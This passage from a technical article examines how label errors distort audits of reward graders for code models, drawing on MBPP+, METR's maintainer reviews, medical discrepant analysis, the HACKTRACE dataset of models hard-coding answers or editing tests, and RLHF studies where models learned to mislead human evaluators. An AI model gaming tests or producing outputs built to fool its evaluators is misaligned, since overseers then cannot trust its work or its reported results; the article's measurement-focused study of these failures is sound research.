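A made-up example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose nine tasks each have ten apparent false positives, nine of which are real bugs. A tenth task has a faulty gold test and 90 apparent false positives, none of which are real bugs. The share of real bugs averages 81% across the ten tasks, but the pooled share is 81 out of 180, or 45%.

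The tasks with faulty tests contribute so many apparent false positives because the model produces one whenever it solves such a task correctly, and once it has learned to do this it does so repeatedly. A real false positive occurs only when the model writes a bug that three tests happen to miss. Four of the tasks described above (267, 639, 771 and 781) supplied 306 of the 1,479 excused outputs, or about a fifth, though the training set had 250 tasks.

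The errors are therefore far from independent. If the 2,821 outputs were independent draws, the 95% confidence interval for the confirmed share would be about 46% to 49%. Zhang instead resampled whole tasks, which gives an interval of 36.4% to 60.5%, about as precise as an audit of 66 independent outputs. With that interval, the corrected false share of acceptances could be anywhere from 5.5% to 9.1%, even before allowing for mistakes in the rules.

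Repeating the training run is little help in predicting the confirmed share on other tasks. The share ranged only from 45.7% to 49.7% across the five Qwen seeds, but every seed used the same tasks and the same faulty tests.

The same caution applies to the other two models. Zhang confirmed 45.37% of the apparent false positives for the DeepSeek model and 62.78% for the Llama model, with intervals only two to four points wide. Those intervals reflect variation between seeds, so they can't be compared with the wide one for Qwen. Zhang also audited the Llama outputs least thoroughly, and 9.3% of the code among that model's failures wasn't valid Python. The Llama figure might well fall with more work, as the Qwen figure did. For all three models, a large part of the apparent false positives were real and a large part were not.

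When an auditor measures the false-invalid rate with known-good items, the number of different tasks matters more than the number of items. One correct program for task 806 would have exposed the bug in its reference solution, and a hundred more for the same task would have added almost no information.

Clustered label errors may also have affected another of Zhang's experiments, which tested whether strong models can recognise their own mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 1,442 solutions that passed the original MBPP tests, and 15.0% of these failed MBPP+, the same share as for the far weaker Qwen model. On 47 of the 65 tasks with such failures, every solution that passed the original tests failed MBPP+. Either a faulty gold test or a consistent misreading of the task would produce that pattern.

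When DeepSeek-V4-Pro then judged its own solutions, it ranked a program that failed MBPP+ as more suspect than a passing one only 62% of the time, compared with 89% for the small models' confirmed errors. Zhang warns that the two sets of programs differ too much for a direct comparison. If many of the failing programs were correct, the 62% figure also counts some of the judge's correct assessments as errors.

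### Wrong code that passed both suites

Zhang's rules covered only the outputs on which the two suites disagreed in one direction, so the recheck could remove false positives but not add any. About 15,990 other Qwen outputs passed both suites, and all of them count as correct. For every 1% of these that are wrong, the false share of acceptances rises by about 0.85 percentage points. If 9.2% were wrong, they would offset the false positives that the recheck removed, and the share would return to 15.0%.

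MBPP+ runs about 105 tests on very short programs, so a miss rate that high seems unlikely. It probably isn't zero, though, because the gold tests share their reference solutions with the benchmark. A program for task 806 that made the same mistake as the reference would pass all 48 faulty tests, so MBPP+ would label it valid and Zhang's audit would not cover it.

Across the three models trained on the MBPP+ tests, 494 of 39,584 rewarded outputs (1.25%) failed the original tests, and these disagreements were not classified either. Some of those programs may be wrong in a way that only the original tests catch. Others may be correct, since the maintainers had already found faulty tests in the original MBPP. The 9.2% estimate for f assumes that the original tests never rejected a correct program.

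### Measurement and training

The false labels changed the measured number of rewarded mistakes but did not affect how the audited models trained, because their reward came only from the original tests, not from MBPP+. When one of the models solved task 806 correctly, the original tests rightly rewarded it, and the audit wrongly counted the solution as a rewarded mistake.

The models trained on the MBPP+ tests were rewarded according to the faulty gold labels, so they earned nothing for correct solutions that MBPP+ rejected. In the Qwen runs, the reward rate was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests than with MBPP+, which Gupta and Joshi list as a case of inflated reward. The 1,479 excused outputs are 4.6% of all outputs in the runs on the original tests, so roughly half of the difference may be reward that MBPP+ wrongly withheld.

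To find out whether the weaker tests had damaged the models, Zhang compared the two versions of the Qwen model on 292 tasks that neither had trained on. The version trained on MBPP+ scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand that a difference of up to 1.5 points would count as harmless, and the result is well inside that limit. Both versions had improved on the untrained model by similar amounts.

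This is evidence that replacing the original tests with MBPP+ would have helped little, at least for models of this size over 400 steps. It is weaker evidence that rewarding wrong code does no harm, because the original tests accepted some bad programs while MBPP+ rejected some good ones, and the effects of these errors may partly cancel out. A perfect test suite might have produced a better model than either.

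GRPO also limits the damage. Within each group of eight programs for a task, a wrong program that passes gets the same credit as a right one, so training does not favor the wrong one unless every passing program in the group is wrong. In the Qwen runs, the passing programs were all apparent false positives in 11.9% of the groups that had at least one. This figure overstates the problem, because on a task like 267 the passing programs in such a group could all be correct.

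Zhang found no sign that the models were learning to exploit the weak tests. The share of apparent false positives stayed roughly level for the Qwen and Llama models and fell slightly for the DeepSeek model. It also didn't grow when Zhang repeated the DeepSeek and Llama runs for 800 steps, although a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang picked out eleven tasks with a characteristic wrong output. Among programs that passed only the original tests, untrained models produced that output at least as often as trained ones on nine of the eleven tasks.

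On five of those eleven tasks (267, 639, 771, 781 and 806), the error was often in MBPP+. The supposedly wrong output on such a task may be the right answer, so it is unsurprising that an untrained model sometimes produces it. Zhang's conclusion doesn't depend on these tasks, since five of the other six show the same result.

The label errors matter more for a method that Zhang recommends for finding weak reward tests before training. The auditor draws 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail MBPP+. For the Qwen model, this count predicted which tasks would later produce apparent false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the counts before and after training use the same gold labels, so a faulty MBPP+ test rejects good programs in both. The method therefore finds tasks where the two suites disagree but cannot determine which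 suite is wrong. Fixing the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the apparent false positives, but on some of those tasks the MBPP+ tests are the ones that need fixing.

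## Maintainers who rejected a third of known-good patches

Zhang could settle most disputes about MBPP by running a program on an input. A gold label is harder to check when it records an expert's opinion about whether code is good enough. A March 2026 study by METR used labels of this kind and also measured how often the experts rejected work that their own projects had already accepted.

METR asked four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They decided whether to merge each patch or request changes. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged to fix the issues. The maintainers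 knew that some patches were human-written, but not which ones. They approved only 68% of those 47 patches.

The benchmark's tests, which are the grader here, had accepted 265 of the AI patches. The other 31 came from a pilot and a secondary check. For the main comparison, METR assumed the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The maintainers' approval rate averaged 34.9 percentage points below the tests' pass rate across the five models. METR then divided the approval rates by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points.

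The two gaps together imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and that maintainers approved about 23%, or 34% after the division. The approval rate among passing patches was therefore about 40%, or 58% after the division. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

METR cautions that the models had one attempt at each issue, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so it doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code. It also notes that the maintainers lacked the automated checks that normally run on a proposed change. To compensate, METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, so they knew the grader's verdict but not who wrote each patch.

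### What the 47 merged patches measure

The merged patches serve as known-good items, so the share that maintainers rejected is an estimate of the false-invalid rate a. METR reports only a rounded approval rate of 68%, but with 47 patches that can only mean 32 approvals and 15 rejections. The estimate of a is therefore 32%.

With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 46%. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 330 merged patches, but the three projects contribute only 95 issues to the benchmark.

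That interval also treats the 15 rejections as independent, although they came from four people. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, and METR divided the scikit-learn patches between the other two. The corrected gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The pytest reviewer may have been unusually strict, or the pytest patches may have been worse. A second reading of the same patches would have helped distinguish these explanations.

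The estimate also depends on what reviewers are asked. The maintainers rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and gave about 85% of the merged patches a rating of at least 80%. At least eight of the 15 patches they rejected must have received such a rating. If the label had been "at least 80% of the way to mergeable", the same reviews would have given a false-invalid rate of about 15%.

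Some of the 47 known-good patches may also be faulty. All of them pass the benchmark's tests, but this is weak evidence because, as METR's *Research Update* (2025) explains, the people who wrote the patches also wrote those tests. Later repairs are better evidence. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,063 merged human changes in popular projects and found that 95 (2.3%) needed a verified fix within 30 days. At that rate, about one of METR's 47 patches would be faulty, far too few to explain 15 rejections, although some bugs take longer than a month to surface.

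Passing tests can be a less reliable guarantee that a patch is correct. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) rechecked 30 AI patches that had passed both the SWE-bench Verified tests and a strengthened suite, and reclassified three as wrong because each failed on an input that the official fix handles and no test covers. If a tenth of METR's merged patches were also faulty, and the maintainers rejected all of those, the false-invalid rate would be 24% instead of 32%.

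### When dividing by 68% works

Let q be the share of reviewed AI patches that are truly valid. Maintainers approve valid patches at the rate 1 − a and invalid ones at the missed-hack rate b (which here covers honest failures too), so

approval rate = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

If all the merged human patches are valid, the maintainers approve them at the rate 1 − a′, where a′ is the false-invalid rate on human work. METR's corrected figure is the first rate divided by the second:

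corrected rate = [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b] / (1 − a′)

This equals q if the maintainers never approve a bad patch (b = 0) and are equally strict with good patches from people and from models (a = a′). The division then removes the label error exactly, apart from sampling error.

If b is above zero and a equals a′, the corrected rate is always too high. For example, if maintainers approved one bad patch in ten, a model that wrote only bad patches would still get a corrected rate of 15%. The 47 merged patches can't be used to estimate b, because that requires patches known to be bad.

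Unequal strictness can move the result either way. METR hid each patch's source, but concedes that a maintainer might recognise an old merged patch or guess from the style that a model wrote a new one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that they didn't reject code merely because an AI had written it, though some described scrutinising it more closely when they couldn't see that a person had taken responsibility for it. If METR's maintainers did the same, a would be higher than a′ and the correction would be too small.

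The table shows what the 40% approval rate among test-passing patches would mean under different assumptions. Each row changes only the assumption named.

| Assumption | Truly valid share of test-passing AI patches |
|---|---|
| METR's: b = 0 and a = a′ = 32% | 58% |
| Maintainers approve 10% of bad patches | 51% |
| Maintainers approve 20% of bad patches | 41% |
| Maintainers reject 45% of valid AI patches | 72% |
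| Maintainers reject 20% of valid AI patches | 49% |
| A tenth of the merged human patches are faulty | 52% |

Uncertainty in the 68% baseline matters about as much. METR reports a standard error of 2.7 points for the 24.2-point gap, but this excludes the baseline's sampling error. The baseline's confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 15 and 29 points. The tests still pass many more patches than these maintainers would merge, but "roughly half" is an imprecise estimate.

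METR's main analysis uses reviews only of patches that the grader had accepted, so its figures measure the share of acceptances that are false. Converting that share to a false-positive rate requires METR's other assumption, that the tests never reject a valid patch. On that assumption, f* is 45% with the maintainers' raw labels, and f is 36% after the division. METR checked 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. This roughly supports the assumption, but one in 27 is compatible with a rate as high as 19%. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly because tests in the original SWE-bench could reject correct fixes, and has since stopped using the Verified version too.

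Even with a third of good patches mislabelled, the measured false-positive rate f* is only about a quarter too high, because by METR's corrected figures about two thirds of the AI patches were invalid.

### The same standard with 1% hacks

The constructed audit of 10,000 outputs used a false-invalid rate of 2%. If that rate were 32% and everything else stayed the same, the labeller would mark 98 hacks and 3,168 valid outputs invalid. The grader would accept about five of those hacks and 3,010 of those valid outputs, so the measured false-positive rate f* would be 92%, while the true rate is 5%.

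An auditor can learn almost nothing about the grader from an f* this high, because f* would be 92% if the grader accepted no hacks and 95% if it accepted every hack. Even if the auditor knew a and t exactly, sampling error alone would leave f uncertain by about 30 points either way. The auditor wouldn't know a exactly, and moving it across the confidence interval from METR's 47 patches shifts f* from 91% to 93%, which is most of the gap between those two cases.

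Dividing the labeller's approval rate by a baseline rate for known-good patches doesn't make the audit precise enough. Of the 9,410 outputs the grader accepts, 99.95% are valid, and the labeller would approve about 68%. Dividing by a baseline of exactly 68% gives the right answer, but dividing by 80% gives 85%, and dividing by 54% gives an impossible 126%. An auditor can't measure a false share of 0.05% when the corrected estimate varies by tens of points.

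A more lenient standard would still leave f* high. With the 15% false-invalid rate from the maintainers' progress ratings, f* would be 89%. Even if the maintainers had approved all 47 merged patches, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that a was below about 6%, and a rate of 6% would give an f* of 82%.

If the auditor required a unanimous vote for "invalid", they would need about eight maintainers with independent mistakes to bring f* within about a point of the true 5%. Maintainers of the same project probably share many preferences, so their mistakes are probably not independent.

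### Mergeable code and working code

The calculations so far count all 15 rejections as mistakes, but some may have been reasonable. The projects' standards may have changed since they merged these patches. A maintainer might also have a sound objection that an earlier reviewer missed or let pass. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul argues that good style is a matter of the maintainer's opinion.

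Reviewers routinely ask for more than working code. *Learning From Developers* (2026) analysed ten years of Linux patch reviews and found that 40.0% of the feedback concerned design, 11.8% style and 8.2% security. *SWE-Gate* (2026) describes a change that did what the project had requested but altered a public interface. The reviewer recommended adding a parameter instead, because changing the interface could have broken other people's programs. The original version would have passed tests that checked only the requested behaviour.

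*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, gives an example of two versions of a patch that behave identically. The task was to send every warning through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, but the two could differ if someone later changed the function. The benchmark treats this risk as a reason to fail the patch.

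A project's decision not to merge a contribution is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't work. *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark built from proposed additions to a library of formal mathematics, checked 30 proposals that were never merged and found a documented technical concern for only 20. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 35.7% of rejected AI contributions were clear failures by the AI. Even a merged contribution may partly reflect the reviewer's work, since *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 15.4% of merged AI contributions had needed explicit reviewer involvement.

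However, the maintainers in METR's study had reasons beyond taste for rejecting patches. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many of the rejected AI patches had basic functional faults despite passing the tests.

The f* of 92% is correct if "invalid" means "not mergeable" and the labeller is right that 32% of the working outputs in the constructed audit aren't fit to merge. There are then 3,268 invalid outputs instead of 100, and the grader accepts 92% of them because it checks only whether the code works. If "invalid" means "hacked", the true rate is 5%. A developer who wants to train a model to write mergeable code should worry about the 92%, but it isn't evidence that the grader is rewarding thousands of hacks.

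An auditor can avoid the confusion by asking about function and quality separately, as *SWE-Gate* does with tests for each. METR's review form already asked maintainers whether they had rejected a patch for its core functionality, for breaking other code or for code quality. In an audit for hacks, a complaint about code quality alone shouldn't make the gold label "invalid". The auditor would then have to estimate *a* by the same rule, counting only the known-good items that a reviewer had called broken.

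## Rechecking only the disagreements

Labelling every output twice takes a lot of work, so auditors often recheck only the outputs where the grader and the gold label disagree. Zhang's recheck of the MBPP programs covered only one kind of disagreement. The constructed audit of 10,000 outputs, with 1% hacks and 2% random label errors, has 680 disagreements. In 487 of them, the grader rejected an output labelled valid. The other 193 are the apparent false positives, and they are the obvious ones to recheck first because 188 of them are the labeller's mistakes.

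### What the second look repairs in the audit of 10,000

Suppose the second reviewer is always right. Rechecking the 193 disagreements corrects the labels on the 188.1 valid outputs and leaves 4.9 accepted hacks. The grader also rejected 103 outputs labelled invalid, so f* falls from 65% to 4.9/107.9, or 4.5%, close to the true 5%.

The rechecked false-positive rate is slightly too low because nobody rechecked the 103 outputs that the grader and the labeller both marked as hacks. About ten of these are valid, but they still count as hacks that the grader caught. This error grows when hacks are rarer or labels are worse. If hacks make up 0.1% of outputs, the same recheck gives a rate of 2.5%, half the true rate. If they make up 1% but the labels have the 32% false-invalid rate of METR's maintainers, it gives 1.9%.

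The table shows the effect of rechecking different parts of the sample. The last column uses a labeller who makes the same random false-invalid errors but misses 80% of the hacks that the grader accepted.

| Outputs rechecked | Number | f*, random misses | f*, labeller misses 80% of accepted hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65% | 65% |
| Accepted, labelled invalid | 193 | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| All disagreements | 680 | 4.5% | 0.9% |
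| Everything labelled invalid | 296 | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| Everything except outputs accepted and labelled valid | 783 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

If the labeller's misses are random, the most efficient option is to recheck everything labelled invalid, including the outputs that the grader rejected. This takes 103 more reviews than rechecking the apparent false positives alone, and it removes every false "invalid" label. Rechecking the 487 outputs that the grader rejected but the labeller marked valid takes far more reviews and barely improves the measured false-positive rate.

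None of the partial rechecks helps with the labeller in the last column. This labeller called four of the five accepted hacks valid, so the grader and the label agree on those four and they are not rechecked. The recheck changes the measured rate from 65%, which is 13 times too high, to 1%, which is about five times too low. The low rate may be the worse error, because a developer would probably investigate a rate of 65% but might start training after seeing 1%.

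If all disagreements are rechecked perfectly, f* cannot exceed the true rate. The recheck misses any hacks that the grader accepted and the labeller marked valid, so the count of accepted hacks is either right or too low. It also misses any valid outputs that the grader rejected and the labeller marked invalid, so the count of rejected hacks is either right or too high.

Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the second reviewer had an independent 2% error rate, rechecking the 193 would give 7.7% with random misses.

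### Twenty-five apparent false alarms

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) rechecked some agreements as well as disagreements. They altered one claim in a set of source passages, had three language models answer questions from the altered passages, and had the same models judge the answers against the originals. The gold label, which came from another language-model step, recorded whether an answer had adopted the altered claim. But the judges were looking for any factual error, so when a judge found a different error, the label made it look like a false alarm.

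"Positive" here means that the judge flagged the answer as wrong, which for a grader would be a rejection. One person reviewed 88 cases.

| Name in the paper | In a grader's terms | Reviewed | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Rejected, labelled valid | 25 | 22 valid detections of another error, 2 label mistakes, 1 unclear |
| True negative | Accepted, labelled valid | 31 | No missed errors |
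| True positive | Rejected, labelled invalid | 23 | 21 correct, 1 right for the wrong reason, 1 label mistake |
| False negative | Accepted, labelled invalid | 9 | 6 real misses, 3 label mistakes |

None of the 25 apparent false positives was a genuine false alarm. In one, an answer about lease accounting avoided the altered claim but attributed a rule to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, while the source attributes it to a different body. Selvam and Ghosh put the upper bound on genuine false alarms at about 12%, using the rule that if no events occur in n cases, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If the unclear case was a false alarm, the bound is about 18%.

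These 25 cases are wrongful rejections, so they don't affect f. The relevant cases are the nine answers that judges accepted but that had gold labels of "incorrect". The label was wrong in three of them, but nine cases are too few to give a useful rate.

The reviewer also checked the 31 true negatives because the review used a broader standard than the gold label, so answers that no judge flagged could still contain errors. Reviewing only the 25 disagreements would have counted the extra errors the judges found but not those they missed. The reviewer found no missed errors among the 31, which is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. If the 31 were a random sample of the experiment's 878 true negatives, the full set could contain up to about 85 missed errors, in addition to the 232 misses already recorded.

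The sample wasn't random, however, because Selvam and Ghosh drew at most 12 cases from each combination of answer type and outcome. The reviewer worked through the 153 cases in shuffled order and completed the first 88. Selvam and Ghosh present the review as an explanation of the apparent false positives, not an estimate of how common false alarms are.

Shuffling all four kinds of cases together also keeps the reviewer from inferring the grader's verdicts. If a pile contains only accepted outputs that someone has called invalid, a reviewer who knows how the auditor assembled it can tell that the grader accepted every item, even if the form hides the verdict. Selvam and Ghosh's reviewer saw the verdicts anyway, though, because the task was to decide whether each judge was right.

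### A blind sample from every category

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 173,561 coding runs by Qwen3-8B, a small language model that sometimes hard-coded answers or edited the tests. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs as honest or as one of several kinds of shortcut, and a simple rule labelled the rest honest. An annotator from outside the research team then labelled 305 runs without seeing GPT-5.4's labels. The sample covered every category and included 30 runs labelled by the rule.

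The annotator agreed with the existing labels on 97.0% of the runs and disagreed on nine. In two of these, GPT-5.4 had flagged a program for printing a constant that was the correct answer to every input. Five involved edits to the test file that the annotator didn't regard as shortcuts, and two were borderline cases of code written for one visible input. Seven of the nine were among the 165 runs labelled as shortcuts. The other two were among the 140 labelled honest, so rechecking only the flagged runs would have missed them.

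The 97.0% comes from a sample that deliberately over-represents some categories, so it isn't the accuracy of the whole dataset. The annotator also used a language model to help read the code, which might have introduced errors that GPT-5.4 shares.

The annotator confirmed all 30 of the rule's labels, but that result alone is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, and an earlier version of the labels had an error rate that high. At first, Jiang and colleagues sent a run to GPT-5.4 only if it had passed or changed the visible tests and its solution had at least 20 characters. They then judged a random sample of 1,000 excluded runs with editable tests and found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file and written no solution, so the length filter had excluded them.

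Judging the other runs of that type, and every failed run with read-only tests, brought the number of added shortcuts to 8,413, about a quarter of the shortcuts in the final labels. The random sample suggests that about 0.5% of the runs still unjudged are shortcuts.

More than half of the added shortcuts were failed attempts that the visible tests had rejected. An auditor who scored those tests against the earlier labels would have left these attempts out of the denominator and overestimated f. Partial checking can therefore bias f* upward or downward, depending on which outputs go unread.

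### The medical dispute over discrepant analysis

Medical researchers call the practice discrepant analysis, and they argued about it for years. The main case was a new generation of chlamydia tests that detect the bacterium's DNA. The older reference method, growing the bacterium in culture, misses some infections. When a DNA test found one of these, researchers comparing the two methods counted it as a false positive. They therefore ran a third test on samples that were positive on the DNA test but negative in culture, and reclassified the patient as infected if the third test was also positive.

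Reference errors can distort a test's measured accuracy enough to justify a correction. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a constructed example in which such errors make a test that detects 98% of infections appear to detect 67.1%.

Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that discrepant analysis overstates both sensitivity and specificity, even when the third test is perfect. Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, defended the method, arguing that its specificity estimates are typically less biased than those from culture alone. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected that defence.

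An invented example shows why each side was partly right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are infected. Culture detects 70% of the infections and gives no false positives, while the DNA test detects 90% and wrongly flags 1% of uninfected patients. The two tests' errors are independent, and a perfect third test rechecks the samples that were positive on the DNA test but negative on culture.

| | True value | Compared with culture | After the third test |
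|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Specificity | 99.0% | 97.6% | 99.0% |

The third test corrects the specificity estimate, as Green and colleagues argued. But it makes the sensitivity estimate, which had been correct, too high, because it adds infections that the DNA test found and none that both tests missed. It also corrects the specificity only if it is independent of the DNA test. If it too detects DNA and reacts to the same contamination, it will confirm some of the false positives. Confirming half of them would put the measured specificity at 99.5% and make the false-positive rate look half as high as it is.

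Infections correspond to hacks here, so an auditor needs the sensitivity to find f, and that is the figure discrepant analysis distorts in this example.

Rechecking only the disagreements can do more damage than this, but it can also make the figures more accurate. Hawkins and colleagues show that the corrected figures are never lower than the originals but can be nearer to the truth or further from it. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) finds that the bias is usually upward, and that its direction and size can be predicted from the accuracy of the three tests. That prediction requires knowing the accuracy of the new test, which the researchers are still trying to measure.

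The US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews diagnostic tests before they go on sale, firmly advises against rechecking only the disagreements. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) works through an example with 220 patients, of whom 51 have the disease. The new test misses seven of them, or 13.7%. Compared with an imperfect reference test, it appears to miss 4 of 44, or 9.1%. A perfect retest of the nine patients on whom the two tests disagree reduces this to 1 of 46, or 2.2%. The estimate was already too low, and the retest made it much less accurate because both tests had missed the disease in six patients who were never retested.

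Overall agreement in that example rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, but the FDA points out that agreement would also improve if a coin toss settled the disagreements. In the constructed audit, tossing a coin for each of the 680 disagreements would raise the grader's agreement with the labels from 93.2% to 96.6% and cut f* from 65% to 22%. A large fall in f* after a recheck is therefore not evidence that the reviewer judged the cases accurately.

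The practice continued anyway, and McAdam (2001), in *Author's Reply*, called its frequency "surprising and disappointing". *A 30-Min Nucleic Acid Amplification Point-of-Care Test for Genital Chlamydia trachomatis Infection* explains that its researchers used the method because they had limited time and money. They settled each disagreement by a majority of three tests, one of which was the test they were evaluating. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, a study in Fiji, used the same rule. In an audit of a reward grader, this rule would count the grader's own label as one of the three votes on the correct label.

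The FDA recommends reporting the original table and listing any retest results separately. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* does this, reporting an investigation of the disagreements but leaving the performance figures unchanged. In a grader audit with 1% hacks, however, the unchanged figure of 65% isn't useful either.

### Sampling the cases where grader and label agree

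The alternative is to recheck some of the agreements as well. The FDA considers both this and a reliable final test essential for an unbiased estimate. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that discrepant analysis, which rechecks only the disagreements, is typically not recommended, and notes modified versions that recheck more than the disagreements.

Hawkins and colleagues show how to calculate sensitivity when the auditor rechecks a random sample from each of the four cells. The auditor multiplies the share of each sample found to be diseased by the size of its cell, then recomputes the sensitivity from the totals. In their invented example of 3,000 patients, with 200 retests in each cell, the sensitivity is 95.6%, compared with 90% against the imperfect reference. They calculate that these 800 retests give as precise an estimate as about 1,450 retests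 of patients chosen without regard to the first two results.

About two thirds of the patients in that example have the disease. When the target is rare, the cell that matters most is large and contains very few targets. In the constructed audit with the labeller who misses 80% of accepted hacks, 9,221 outputs are accepted and labelled valid, and four of them are hacks. Suppose the auditor rechecks every output outside this cell and a random 200 inside it. About 92% of the time, the 200 will include none of the four hacks, and the estimate of f will be 1.0%. If the 200 include one hack, the auditor will estimate that the whole cell contains 46, and the estimate of f will rise to 33%.

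The auditor would need to recheck about 4,900 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the four. Rechecking half the cell would give the estimate of f a standard error of about two percentage points, which is tolerable for a true rate of 5%, but it would take nearly half as much work as a second complete audit. The 31 clean cases in *Eval-Pair Matrix* are a useful control for that experiment, but 31 clean cases in this cell would be compatible with about 900 accepted hacks.

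The recheck also has to be extremely accurate. If the second reviewer wrongly marked one in a thousand valid outputs as hacks, a full recheck of the cell would produce about nine false hacks alongside the four real ones. The auditor would therefore need to confirm each apparent hack from this cell again before counting it.

A one-sided recheck can still support more limited claims. Each accepted hack it confirms is a real fault in the grader, so the auditor can report the number confirmed as a minimum count of faults. The recheck can also help compare graders. Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001), in *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia*, estimated relative accuracy because published studies had confirmed only some of the disagreements, and relative measures are less affected by that omission.

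On the same 10,000 outputs, if the labeller misses hacks at random, a recheck would confirm about 4.9 accepted hacks for the grader with f = 5% and 9.8 for the one with f = 10%. Neither count gives the true rate, because the total number of hacks is unknown, but that total is the same for both graders and cancels out, so the ratio of two is correct. The comparison fails if the labeller shares more blind spots with one grader than with the other, because that grader's accepted hacks are then less likely to reach the second reviewer.

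## Evaluators fooled by the same outputs as the grader

If the grader and the labeller both accept a hack, rechecking their disagreements won't find it, and such shared misses can make f* lower than the true false-positive rate. We have some reason to expect shared misses, because training teaches the model to produce whatever the grader accepts. A person or another model may accept a confident argument, or a program that passes simple tests, as easily as the grader does.

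### People with a few minutes per output

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people spotted a model's errors before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method trained the model against an imperfect automatic grader that imitates human ratings.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). For each question, it chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One grader was trained on ratings of such arguments, and another on users' general preferences between chatbots.

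The other task was programming. In a pilot study, evaluators tried only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the grader accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, about 34 per problem.

Evaluators then checked outputs for 250 questions per task, from before and after training. For the passages, 35 people had three minutes per answer and could consult the full text. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

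| Task and grader | All verdicts wrong, before | After | Wrong outputs approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific grader | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general grader | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns are missed-hack rates (b), which here also cover honest mistakes. Wen and colleagues call them human false-positive rates and give the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, meaning percentage points. They calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increases. After training, evaluators approved more than half of the wrong answers about the passages.

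Before training, the wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even when they did worse on the full test suite. The code also became harder to read, and evaluators made more mistakes even though they spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds, compared with 540).

These rates don't separate outputs that the grader accepted from those it rejected, but they can give a rough estimate of the possible effect. Suppose evaluators missed rejected hacks at the rate from before training and accepted hacks at the rate from after it, and never marked a valid output invalid. A true false-positive rate of 5% would then be measured as 3.7% with the programming figures and 3.0% with the figures for the task-specific grader. The real difference in how often evaluators miss accepted and rejected hacks could be larger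 or smaller.

Evaluators this rushed would also reject many good outputs. The overall error rate is an average of a and b, which suggests that a was also around 30% for programs before training, close to the 32% for METR's maintainers. In an audit with 1% hacks, such frequent rejections of good outputs would hide any shared blind spot.

### The reanalysis of the training set-up

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the passage experiment but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

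They traced this to missing text. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The grader received none of the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the grader could reward arguments only for how convincing they sounded.

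Chandna and colleagues corrected the experiment that used the general grader. They gave the full passage to both the model and the grader, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 (which can read longer texts), and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it fell from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment.

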